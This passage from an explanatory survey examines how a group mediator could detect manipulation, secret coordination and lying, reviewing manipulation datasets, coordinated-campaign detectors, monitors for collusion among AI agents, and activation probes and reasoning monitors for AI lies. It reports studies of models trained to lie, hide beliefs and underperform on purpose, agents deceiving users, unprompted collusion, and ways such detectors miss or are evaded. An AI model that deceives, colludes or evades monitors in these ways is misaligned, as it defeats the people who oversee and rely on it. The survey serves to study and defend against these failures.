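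The students' agreement on whether a dialogue contained any manipulation was 0.596 on Fleiss' kappa, another scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Wang and colleagues call this moderate and expected it because the judgement is subjective. All three students agreed on 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues. Researchers often test detectors on this "consensus" set, which leaves out the cases that people find hardest.

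The definition also affects what a detector learns. Wang and colleagues define manipulation as using language to influence someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit, and one of their 11 techniques is "persuasion or seduction". Unlike the working definition used here, their definition doesn't require the speaker to exploit a weakness or bypass the other person's judgement. A strict reader could therefore count a department head as a manipulator for giving her colleagues excellent reasons to fund her project.

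Later datasets moved away from film scripts. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, built one from 5,000 dialogues in unscripted web videos. Their annotators had to score at least 85% on a test using Wang's labels, so the dataset partly reflects the earlier judgements about what counts as manipulation. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) introduced a dataset of reality-show conversations with more than two speakers. This is closer to a mediator's situation, where pressure can come from several people, whether or not they planned it together.

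### Does it help to infer intent first?

GPT-4 Turbo was 65.7% accurate on Wang and colleagues' test when it was given no examples. But about 69% of the dialogues in the consensus set were manipulative, so a program that always answered "manipulative" would have been more accurate. GPT-4 Turbo also flagged 312 of the 899 non-manipulative dialogues in that set, or 35%, as manipulative. Wang and colleagues observed that it tended to mistake rudeness for manipulation.

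In *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, Ma, Na and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 read a whole dialogue and summarise what each speaker was trying to achieve, then use the dialogue and both summaries to judge whether there was manipulation. On a sample of about 875 dialogues, adding the summaries cut the number of manipulative dialogues it missed from 187 to 130 but raised false alarms from 96 to 110.

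| Test | Detector | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "manipulative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MentalManip | GPT-4 Turbo, as tested by Wang and colleagues | 65.7% | About 69% |
| MentalManip | Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned by Wang and colleagues | 76.8% | About 69% |
| MentalManip, different sample | GPT-4, without intent summaries | 67.7% | About 69% |
| MentalManip, different sample | GPT-4, with intent summaries | 72.6% | About 69% |

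Ma and colleagues argue that the fall in missed cases matters more than the extra false alarms, because they want to protect people from psychological harm, but a mediator has different priorities. The paper's figures imply that the false alarm rate rose from about 36% to 41% when intent summaries were added. If 5% of conversations were manipulative, about 9% of those flagged would be manipulative, with or without the summaries.

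The summaries may also encourage suspicion. Ma and colleagues checked 50 of them by hand and found that 82% identified the right manipulator. All 50 came from manipulative dialogues, so the check doesn't show how often GPT-4 attributes a bad motive to someone who has none.

Intent summaries did less well on courtroom conversations. In *CLAIM*, Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,063 conversations from real courts and television court shows. Always answering "manipulative" would be about 62% accurate. Mistral 7B, a small model, was 66.7% accurate when given a few examples, and intent summaries alone produced the same score. Accuracy rose to 73.1% when the researchers also trained the model on courtroom conversations and divided the work among several AI agents. The full system named the main manipulator correctly in 60.9% of cases, which is a poor basis for deciding whose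 message a mediator should question.

Training has produced larger gains than prompting. Abdidizaji, Kowsher and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Detection of Implicit Influential Patterns in Conversations via Data Augmentation*, had a reasoning model read each MentalManip dialogue ten times and mark the manipulative lines. They then trained a small Llama model to find those lines, and after that to classify whole dialogues. It was 82.6% accurate on the consensus set, with 87.1% precision and 89.0% recall. Gao and colleagues trained a smaller model using a larger model's explanations of right answers and criticisms of wrong explanations, and report that this raised accuracy by 14.0% over the strongest alternative.

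An accuracy of 82.6% is a clear improvement, but it depends on a test in which most dialogues are manipulative. The reported scores imply that around 30% of non-manipulative dialogues are wrongly flagged. If only 5% of dialogues were manipulative, about one flag in seven would be correct. Abdidizaji and colleagues' best model for naming manipulation techniques was only 35.7% accurate, so a mediator would often be unable to tell a participant what she had supposedly done wrong.

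### How far do people's beliefs move?

All these detectors are designed to match annotators' opinions of a text. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much participants' own beliefs changed during a conversation. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, who each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. The participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100, discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and then rated the statement again.

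The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six versions of the chatbot. Four versions had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Two of these had a harmful aim, such as steering people towards risky investments, and two had a beneficial one. The remaining two versions had no hidden aim. In each pair, only one version used the participant's personal profile.

Participants' ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, counting moves in either direction. This figure covers all six versions, including those with no hidden aim, so it does not measure the effect of manipulation. The median change was close to zero. However, talking to a version with a harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a person moved towards the harmful belief.

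Shen and colleagues then used GPT-4o to run several existing detection prompts on the conversations. Flags from the MentalManip and CLAIM prompts had almost no correlation with how far a person's belief moved (−0.02 and 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was did slightly better, at 0.14. The flags may still have identified manipulative language correctly, but they didn't show which conversations had changed someone's mind.

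Four language models did better when they predicted a person's second rating from the conversation and the first rating. The changes they predicted had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real ones. Adding the person's profile made little difference for most models.

The predictions were less useful than those correlations suggest. GPT-4o, the best model, was wrong by 14.3 points on average. Predicting no change every time would have been wrong by 15.7 points, the average size of the real changes. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B had slightly larger average errors than that. These are old models, and a stronger one might predict better, but people also vary a great deal in how they respond to the same kind of conversation.

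*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this result. Thirteen models gave advice in 1,000 scenarios, and an AI judge scored each conversation for 15 manipulative tactics. Higher total scores went with much weaker user resistance to influence (a correlation of −0.89).

But the "user" was GPT-4o playing a role, and another version of GPT-4o was the judge. Yue and colleagues also calculated the correlation from 65 averages, each covering 200 conversations, which smooths out most of the differences between individual conversations. Their result suggests tactic scores predict how one language model will react on average. Shen's results are better evidence about whether a mediator could predict how a particular person will react.

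### Tactic, intent or effect?

A detector could look for manipulative tactics, manipulative intent or harmful effects. The research above mixes the three. MentalManip's annotators label tactics, Ma and colleagues infer intent, and Shen and colleagues measure effects.

The strongest argument for targeting tactics is that a group can agree in advance which ones to rule out, such as using a colleague's job insecurity to hurry a decision. Participants would know the rule, and anyone whose message was flagged could dispute the flag by pointing to the text. The mediator would also not have to accuse anyone of bad motives. However, even trained people often disagree about which tactic a message uses. Shen's two annotators chose the same tactic label for only 55% of the turns they both read.

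Looking for intent to mislead fits the ordinary meaning of deception, which excludes honest mistakes. It can also cover tactics nobody has listed yet, which matters because a person who intends to mislead may try another method if the first one fails. Shen's annotators agreed much more closely on whether the chatbot was pursuing a hidden aim (an alpha of 0.80) than on its tactics (0.47), although they rated only 17 conversations for hidden aims. But the researchers had assigned those aims to the chatbot. A mediator has no such record of what a department head wants, and a model's guess about her motives can't replace one.

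The argument for targeting effects is that a group mainly wants to avoid bad decisions, whatever causes them. Shi and colleagues similarly count an AI model's output as deceptive if it systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, whether or not the model has a goal. An effect-based detector would also ignore clumsy manipulation that fools nobody. Its main weakness is that good arguments change beliefs too. A large change in belief is concerning only if the new belief is false or the person adopted it for reasons she would reject on reflection.

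The choice matters even in a very short exchange. Suppose the heads of conservation, marketing and education have $30,000 left, which could pay for either repairs to the roof over the picture store or an advertising campaign. Each sends one true message.

The head of conservation writes that if the roof leaks, the museum will lose paintings nobody can replace, "and we'll all have to live with that". She is appealing to fear and guilt, but she believes in the danger she describes. Her colleagues already knew about the risk, so her message doesn't change their views.

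The head of marketing replies that visitor numbers rose by 12% during the last campaign. She leaves out that admission was free that month, because she hopes her colleagues will credit the advertising. Both colleagues remember the free admission and ignore her figure.

The head of education then mentions that the roof passed its inspection in May. None of them knows that the inspectors looked only at the public galleries. He honestly believes the picture store is safe, and now the others do too. The head of conservation withdraws her request.

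| Message | Manipulative tactic in the wording? | Intent to mislead? | False belief as a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation: we could lose the paintings | Yes | No | No |
| Marketing: visits rose by 12% | No | Yes | No |
| Education: the roof passed its inspection | No | No | Yes |

A detector that looks for tactics would flag the message from conservation, one that looks for intent would flag marketing's, and one that looks for effects would flag education's. Education's message is the most harmful, although its sender did nothing wrong. If the mediator had asked everyone to rate the roof's safety before and after that message, it would have detected the rise in their confidence, but it would still have needed the inspection report to know that they were mistaken.

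In this case the mediator could help a lot without settling on a definition. It could ask which parts of the building the inspection covered, and whether anything else changed during the advertising campaign. Both questions would bring out missing facts without accusing anyone. Before deleting a message or warning the group about its author, the mediator would need to know the author's intent, because otherwise it might punish the head of education for an honest mistake.

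## Can a mediator detect participants who are secretly acting together?

Suppose the museum's heads of exhibitions and marketing agree over lunch to back each other's requests. In the shared channel, the head of exhibitions writes that an advertising campaign is overdue, and the head of marketing writes that the galleries badly need new lighting. Both may believe what they write. A detector that checked each message for lies or manipulation would find nothing wrong, but the other two department heads would mistake the agreed messages for independent opinions.

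Evidence that participants are secretly acting together comes from how their messages relate to each other. Most research on detecting this comes from social media and usually targets coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together while deceiving other users about who they are or how they are connected. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) give the example that one account changing its username is unremarkable, but a group of accounts passing the same usernames around is probably not a coincidence.

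### Finding clusters of similar accounts

The standard method assumes that genuine users act more or less independently, so it treats surprising similarity between accounts as suspicious. Researchers choose what to compare, such as the links, phrases or images that accounts post, or the times they post. They drop accounts with too little activity to judge, calculate how similar each remaining pair is, and connect only the most similar pairs. Each group of connected accounts is a suspicious cluster.

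Suppose the museum holds an online consultation about selling its car park, and 1,000 accounts comment. The table shows four of these accounts. Each trace has a weight of log₁₀(1,000 / n), where n is the number of accounts that left it, so rarer traces get more weight.

| Trace | Accounts with it | Weight | Ada | Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a newspaper report | 500 | 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
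| Link to an obscure blog post | 10 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The phrase "a gift to our grandchildren" | 10 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comment posted on Tuesday, 9:00 to 9:30 | 100 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Each account becomes a list of numbers, with the weight for each trace it left and zero for the others. A common way to compare two lists, a and b, is cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same pattern):

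similarity = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Ada and Ben score 0.995, and Cal scores 0.94 with each of them. Dee scores 0.35 with Ada, 0.32 with Ben and 0.03 with Cal. If the museum keeps only pairs above 0.9, Ada, Ben and Cal form a cluster that excludes Dee. If every trace had the same weight, Ada and Dee would score 0.71, more than the 0.67 for Ben and Cal, just because Ada and Dee read a popular newspaper and commented at a busy time.

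The mediator can't tell from the calculation what caused the similarity. Ada, Ben and Cal could be one person with three accounts, three employees of a property developer, or three gardeners who copied from the same newsletter.

### Tests on known campaigns

Twitter, now X, used to publish the posts of accounts it had suspended for taking part in influence campaigns. Researchers test detectors against this data as ground truth, although Twitter never fully explained how it identified the accounts. If it relied on similarity between accounts, these tests will overstate how well similarity-based detectors work.

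Researchers often score these detectors by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen campaign account gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary account. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on campaigns from six countries. Earlier methods, each based on one kind of trace, had average AUCs of 0.47 to 0.61. A network that combined five kinds of trace reached 0.83.

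Combining traces helps because campaigns leave different ones. Shared links connected 94% of the Russian campaign accounts but only 44% of the Cuban ones, while shared retweets connected 94% of the Cuban accounts and 59% of the Russian ones. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) compared about 20 methods on 26 campaigns and also found that relying on one trace can miss some campaigns. Methods that counted shared retweets, for example, failed to detect the Iranian campaigns.

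Those 26 campaigns come from *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024), which added 303,000 comparison accounts that had discussed similar topics at the same time. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) reports a newer and much less encouraging test on the same collection, in which five combined signals gave a median AUC of 0.56. Adding the app each account used to post raised it to 0.64, but X no longer provides that information.

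The gap between 0.83 and 0.56 probably reflects differences in both the data and how the researchers combined the signals. Luceri's team linked two accounts if they were similar in any respect. When Pote and colleagues tried this on their data, it linked at least 60% of all possible pairs in every campaign, so having many links revealed little. Their own method required stronger evidence for each link but still didn't separate the accounts well.

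Luceri and colleagues did much better with a model trained on labelled examples, which had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70 across all six countries. But about 6% of the accounts in their data belonged to campaigns. In *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024) found that coordinated accounts made up much less than 1% of the total in all four topics they studied, even though they had picked topics with known campaigns. If the trained model kept the same error rates and only 0.5% of accounts were coordinated, its precision would fall to about 61%.

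### Sincere campaigners also coordinate

Activists share slogans, links and deadlines as a normal part of campaigning. On one day before the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found was 404 accounts that had posted through the same app in favour of stricter gun laws. The method correctly detected that the accounts were coordinated, but this did not mean the people behind them were impostors.

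*Israel-Hamas War on X* (Elmas, Silva and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.5 million tweets, mostly from the first ten weeks of the 2023 war, and found 11 coordinated groups with 541 accounts in total. Misleading claims were concentrated in three of the groups. The others mostly engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. The researchers may have missed some misleading posts, because GPT 5.2 screened 191 posts and a person checked only the 12 it selected.

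A sincere campaign can have some fake supporters. One group of accounts had copied and pasted a genuine ceasefire appeal from a Quaker lobbying organisation. The accounts had posted almost nothing else of their own and retweeted heavily, so Elmas and colleagues suspected that bots had helped to spread the appeal.

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) explains that coordination, inauthenticity and harm are separate properties. It reports good results for detecting coordination but limited success in telling authentic from inauthentic coordination, or harmless from harmful. Smith and colleagues narrowed the search by looking for accounts that promoted the same narratives and also shared traits unrelated to their message, such as recent creation dates. Combining the two kinds of evidence worked better than using either alone. Gardeners who copy the same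 newsletter will repeat its arguments, but they are unlikely to have all opened their accounts in the same week.

Most tests give little evidence of how often a detector would flag genuine campaigners. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that bot-detection benchmarks often produce inflated scores because they compare bots with a random sample of accounts. It recommends testing on genuine users who post as often as bots do. For a mediator, the comparison should also include groups who coordinate openly.

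### One operator, many voices

Copied text used to be a useful clue that participants were acting together, because writing hundreds of different messages took a lot of work. A language model can now write them with little effort from the user. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, and adapt as people respond. The agents need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Because each agent can have its own style and schedule, a swarm can avoid the similarities that older detectors look for.

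In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested detectors against AI-written campaigns. They added fictional campaigns, usually of ten channels, to real data from up to 195 Telegram channels. Each fake channel imitated the voice of a real one and hid its campaign posts among ordinary news commentary.

| What the detector compares | AUC in an easy case | AUC in a harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (reworded posts) |
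| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 (within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (spread over six hours) |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one vague post a day) |

Comparing meaning was clearly the best approach, and it worked even when half of a campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English. The respectable AUCs for quiet campaigns are misleading, because on average one or none of the ten channels that the detector ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

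To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector would also have flagged 16.6% of genuine channels. Roughly 32 flags would have been false for every eight that were correct, a precision of about 20%. The detector wrongly flagged about 30% of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, compared with 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same sources naturally resemble one another.

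Antonakaki and Ioannidis then replaced most of the genuine channels with AI simulations of them. Detection by meaning fell to an AUC of about 0.6, largely because the simulated channels were about 40 times more similar to one another than the real ones were. This suggests that honest participants could all look coordinated if everyone in a conversation uses the same AI writing assistant. Some simulated channels also picked up the campaign's claims and repeated them in their own words. The detector flagged several of these as members, so it can mistake participants who have been persuaded for ones who are taking part in the plan.

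Accounts' actions may be harder to disguise than their writing. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish 99 known Russian troll accounts on Reddit from ordinary users. After three actions per account, the best classifier had a macro F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.74 for one that used the text. The trolls tended to start new threads, while ordinary newcomers usually replied to existing ones. However, the accounts were active between 2015 and 2018, and the classifier was trained on other accounts from the same operation. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that coordinated accounts now adjust their timing and language to imitate genuine communities.

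### Collusion among AI agents

AI agents that share a task or a market can also collude. Collusion means that two or more participants secretly coordinate at the expense of the rest of the group or the people it serves. Suppose the museum uses an AI mediator to run an auction for its lighting contract, and an AI agent bids for each supplier. Two agents might agree that one will bid high so that the other can win at an inflated price.

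The mediator could look for collusion in the agents' messages, but *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) warns that agents may coordinate without visible signs in their transcripts. It proposes examining the agents' internal workings as well. In *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026), monitors read the public messages of groups of three, five or seven agents. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the monitors caught fewer than half of the successful secret pairings in 31 of 36 set-ups.

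Even that rate is high for a mediator, because false alarms add up across agents as they do across messages. If errors were independent, the monitor would falsely flag at least one agent in about 40% of groups of ten honest agents.

Outcomes provide a second signal of secret cooperation. *Colosseum* (2026) audits agents in cooperative tasks such as assigning software jobs and transferring hospital patients. It combines a judge's scores for the conversation logs with measures of regret, meaning how far a result falls short of the best available. If the best assignment of jobs takes 40 hours and the agents choose one that takes 50, their regret is 10 hours.

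High regret might only mean that the agents are bad at the task, and agents might discuss a scheme without carrying it out. A plan in the log followed by a loss that benefits the planners is much stronger evidence than either alone. *Colosseum* reports collusion that nobody prompted, so checking the agents' instructions for a plot would not be enough.

A third option is to compare the agents' choices with what they would do independently. The museum could ask each bidding agent for a price before the agents can communicate, then check whether prices rise once they can. But this wouldn't catch every bad outcome. Kaushik and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues showing that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above competitive levels without communicating. In that case the independent prices would already be too high, and the museum would need an outside estimate of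 a fair price.

Similar behaviour can also be innocent. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that interacting language models can develop shared conventions and biases spontaneously. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) therefore compares colluding groups with honest groups that resemble them. In its test, a group of AI agents discusses a decision for four rounds while some of them secretly work towards a chosen outcome. The honest comparison groups include agents that coordinate legitimately in a private channel, agents that refuse an instruction to collude, agents that openly state a preference, and groups that favour the same outcome because it is cheaper. A detector that flags these groups has learned to recognise agreement or private contact rather than collusion.

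The paper also discusses whether a test should count every attempt at collusion or only those that succeed. An auditor investigating a finished auction might care mainly about successful attempts, but a mediator needs to recognise any attempt because it has to act before the group decides.

### Groups of five or ten

Little of the social media method carries over to a small meeting. Pacheco and colleagues excluded accounts with fewer than five tweets containing images, eight tweets or ten retweets, depending on the trace, because similarities based on less data are unreliable. A department head might write only six messages in a budget discussion. The method also needs many accounts for comparison, to establish which similarities are unusual. In the car park consultation, a phrase that ten of 1,000 accounts used was a strong clue, but if two of five colleagues use the same phrase, one may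 simply have read the other's message.

Votes have the same problem. Suppose five colleagues vote on ten yes-or-no questions, and two of them agree every time. If any two people had a 50% chance of agreeing on each question, the probability that at least one of the ten pairs would agree on all ten questions would be about 1%. But colleagues who work in the same building and read the same documents might agree 80% of the time, which would raise the probability to about 68%, treating the pairs as independent. For ten colleagues, who form 45 pairs, it would be over 99%. The mediator can't interpret the matching votes unless it knows how often these people would normally agree.

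A small group does have some advantages. The museum knows who its department heads are, so nobody can invent extra colleagues to support a request. A mediator can also collect private opinions before the discussion, as the Habermas Machine does, and compare them with what people say later. If the head of marketing privately ranked new lighting last and then argued for it in the meeting, the mediator would have a reason to ask her why. She might simply have heard a good argument, though. And if she had made the deal before giving her private opinion, the mediator would see no change.

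The mediator could also ask everyone whether they have agreed to support anyone else's request. Colleagues with an open alliance can say yes and explain it, and the group can then count their support as one position instead of two. If the heads of exhibitions and marketing both say no, the mediator has no record of what they said at lunch and must still judge whether they are lying.

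## Are AI participants easier to check than people?

Suppose each of the museum's department heads sends an AI agent to argue for them in the shared channel. The exhibitions agent could claim, as its owner did, that the cheapest lighting quote was $60,000. But because an agent is a computer program, someone with enough access to it can examine evidence that no person could provide.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text, often called a chain of thought, might mention the real quote. A model also produces activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it reads and writes. It gives every possible next word a probability, so a confident "no" looks different from a hesitant one. Its operator can also rerun it in the same situation or with one thing changed.

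Reruns are especially useful for establishing ground truth. Researchers can ask a model the same question several times when it has no reason to lie, and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They can also change a task and rerun it to test what leads the model to deceive. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated tasks such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox. They picked 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had misled the user after receiving an official-looking notice at the start. When they delayed the notice by two turns, the model misled the user in 12 of 23 runs. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because they had selected tasks in which the model had already deceived once.

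### Who can look inside an agent?

A developer can examine everything in its own models. Anyone with powerful enough computers can do the same with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that define it. Customers of a commercial service usually can't see the model's activations, although they may see some of its reasoning or its output probabilities.

If the head of exhibitions brings an agent that runs on someone else's computers, the mediator will usually see only its messages, as it would with a person. The mediator also couldn't rerun the agent properly without her private instructions to it. The museum could require every agent to run on the museum's system, or require owners to submit their agents' reasoning. The second option is a weaker safeguard, because a dishonest owner could edit the reasoning first.

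### How the detectors work

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. To train one, researchers collect answers in which the model lied and answers in which it was honest. They record the activations at one layer, which is one of the dozens of stages in the model's processing, and average them over the words of each answer. Each answer becomes a list of thousands of numbers. The simplest kind of probe then compares the two groups:

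d = average for lies − average for honest answers

A new answer with activations z gets the score:

score = (z · d) / ‖d‖

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and ‖d‖ is the length of d. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with an average of (1, 2) for honest answers and (4, 6) for lies. Then d is (3, 4), with length 5. A new answer with activations (3, 5) scores (9 + 20) / 5 = 5.8. The average honest answer scores 2.2 and the average lie scores 7.2.

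The researchers still have to choose a threshold score, and they often set it so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary answers. If that score were 5, the probe would flag the new answer.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compares two activation probes with two other detectors. The Apollo probe reads the model's activations on the suspect message. The Did-You-Lie probe first asks the model whether it lied in its last message, then reads the activations at its yes-or-no answer. Its training examples include both lies the model then admitted and lies it then denied, so the probe can't succeed by relying on the answer alone.

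The third detector, Unrelated Questions, uses the model's output probabilities. It follows a suspect message with 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects and records how much more probable "yes" was than "no" for each one. Logistic regression then turns those 50 numbers into a probability that the message was a lie.

The last detector is a reasoning monitor, a second model that reads the first model's chain of thought and final answer. Cooney and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro as the monitor and withheld from it any system instructions telling the first model to lie. The monitor rated its confidence that the first model was lying from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a flag. This kind of monitor needs no labelled lies for training, but it depends on the reasoning revealing the lie.

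### Models told to lie and models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues first tested the detectors on 31 open-weight models that they told or pressured to lie about trivia. For each model, they used only questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between detector accuracy and a general measure of model capability.

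The researchers suggest that models probably represent internally whether they are being honest, and that detectors can read this more easily in capable models. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Weaker models may also have lied less consistently.

The second test used 13 models that the researchers had trained to lie. For each one, they wrote instructions for a hidden behaviour, collected the model's responses under those instructions, and trained it to respond the same way without them. One model, for example, assumed the user was a woman but denied having any information about the user's gender. Another deliberately did badly at maths in English and denied it.

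The table shows median results for three of the detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5. AUC again measures how well a detector ranks lies above honest answers.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUC, told to lie | AUC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
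| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The detectors' poor results seem to have different causes. When the researchers instead instructed ordinary models to hide the user's gender, the Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions still did little better than chance. They had apparently learned signs of lying about trivia that don't carry over to keeping a secret. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed models, so the training probably caused its drop in accuracy.

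The Apollo probe's AUC of 0.75 also shows that lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, but the threshold, which was set using ordinary answers, was in the wrong place.

Only the reasoning monitor still did well on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage, though, because the researchers had discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. Even with that accuracy, if the monitor were equally accurate on lies and honest answers and 5% of messages were lies, only about 19% of its flags would be correct.

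The researchers discarded those responses because a model trained to say something false might come to believe it, or repeat it as a reflex, and then it wouldn't be lying. They found little evidence that most earlier models of this kind held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. Their own models did better on new tasks that drew on the hidden belief indirectly. For example, when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model that believed the user was a woman used the feminine form. The more capable pair of gender models acted on their hidden belief in 78% of such tests.

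Cooney and colleagues neither asked the models to keep their lies out of their reasoning nor trained them to evade the detectors. Training a model against a lie detector can make it either more honest or better at evading the detector.

### High scores that catch few lies

A probe can usually score lies higher than honest answers and still be useless as a filter. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard probe on a version of Llama that sometimes denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. At the model's middle layer, the probe had an AUC of 0.94, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers, it caught none of the 139 lies. At an earlier layer, its AUC was 0.11, so it usually scored honest answers higher than lies.

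Probes can also learn the wrong thing, as text classifiers do. Al Zami and colleagues built a probe from activations recorded while the model played characters who either hid or admitted what they knew. It flagged 88% of the false denials of knowledge but also 95% of the true ones, because it had mostly learned to recognise "I don't know".

Their most interesting test used 190 replies that all read "I do not know the answer," though the model did know in 78 cases. A classifier that read only the replies could do no better than chance. A probe of the model's activations, trained to distinguish questions the model could answer from questions nobody could answer, had an AUC of 0.79, and 0.84 in a similar test on another model. Activations may therefore contain evidence of lying that the words lack. This isn't conclusive, because the lies and the honest denials were replies to different questions,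 and the method failed on a set of 34 lies from a third model.

The researchers tested six detectors at strict thresholds. Across four models, none caught more than 47% of lies at a false alarm rate of 1%. At a base rate of 5%, catching 47% would give a precision of about 71%, far better than the 13% calculated earlier for a typical text classifier. But the researchers set the threshold using known honest answers from the same situation, which a mediator might not have. A false alarm rate of 1% is also about 40 times the limit for silent deletion.

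The base rate is easier to estimate for AI participants, because the museum can test a model before the meeting. Zhang and colleagues gave agents tasks that put them under pressure without requiring them to lie. An AI judge found deception in 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's 472. With the best-case error rates above, precision would be about 94% at Gemini's base rate and 45% at Astra's.

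Those rates may not carry over to a budget meeting. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on ordinary prompts, and most showed more signs of deception as the task got harder. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave better in it than in the meeting.

### Lessons from a lie-detection competition

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) was a competition to detect lies by AI models. In the "black-box" track, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect model and consult a smaller trusted model. The "white-box" track added access to activations and output probabilities.

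The research group EleutherAI, which led both tracks for most of the month, found that this extra access helped less than expected. Its detectors averaged an AUC of 0.926 without access to the suspect's internals and 0.945 with it, on data that teams could test against repeatedly. In its main method, the trusted model answered the user's question itself, listed the factual claims in the suspect's reply, and then judged whether the reply was deceptive.

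This works partly because language models tend to answer the same questions correctly. EleutherAI tested the idea with 120 trivia questions, half of which the suspect model always answered correctly and half of which it always got wrong. The researchers paired every question with the same apology for not knowing the answer, so the reply was a lie only for the questions the model could answer. Three judge models still distinguished the lies from the honest replies with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether a judge could answer the question gave an AUC of about 0.82.

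A mediator could use this trick when an agent pretends not to know a common fact. It wouldn't help with private facts such as the lighting quote. People in meetings often dispute private facts, so the competition scores probably overstate how well a judge would do in a meeting.

EleutherAI's results with probes were much less encouraging. All five that it examined afterwards scored lies lower than honest answers on at least one new dataset. *Beyond Liars' Bench*, another 2026 evaluation, similarly notes that baseline detectors often fail on new types of lie, especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

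The best detectors instead tended to ask a model questions. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the detector that won the white-box track on the final hidden data used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. EleutherAI had tried a similar method, asking a model to assess its own conversation as though another model had written it. This worked well for one Qwen model but not for the Gemma or Nemotron models, so a mediator couldn't assume it would work on an unfamiliar agent.

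EleutherAI also points out that current benchmarks work best when a model makes a definite claim that researchers can compare with an established belief, so these benchmarks are poorly suited to deception by omission.

### When the mediator has only the dialogue

A mediator without access to an agent's activations can feed the conversation to an open-weight model and read that model's activations instead. Zhang and colleagues did this with transcripts from Gemini, using probes on GLM-4.7-Flash. Their probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught only seven of the 37 deceptive transcripts when they allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns. It caught all 37 when they allowed 5%. The transcripts included records of what the agent had done, such as failed commands, which a mediator might not have.

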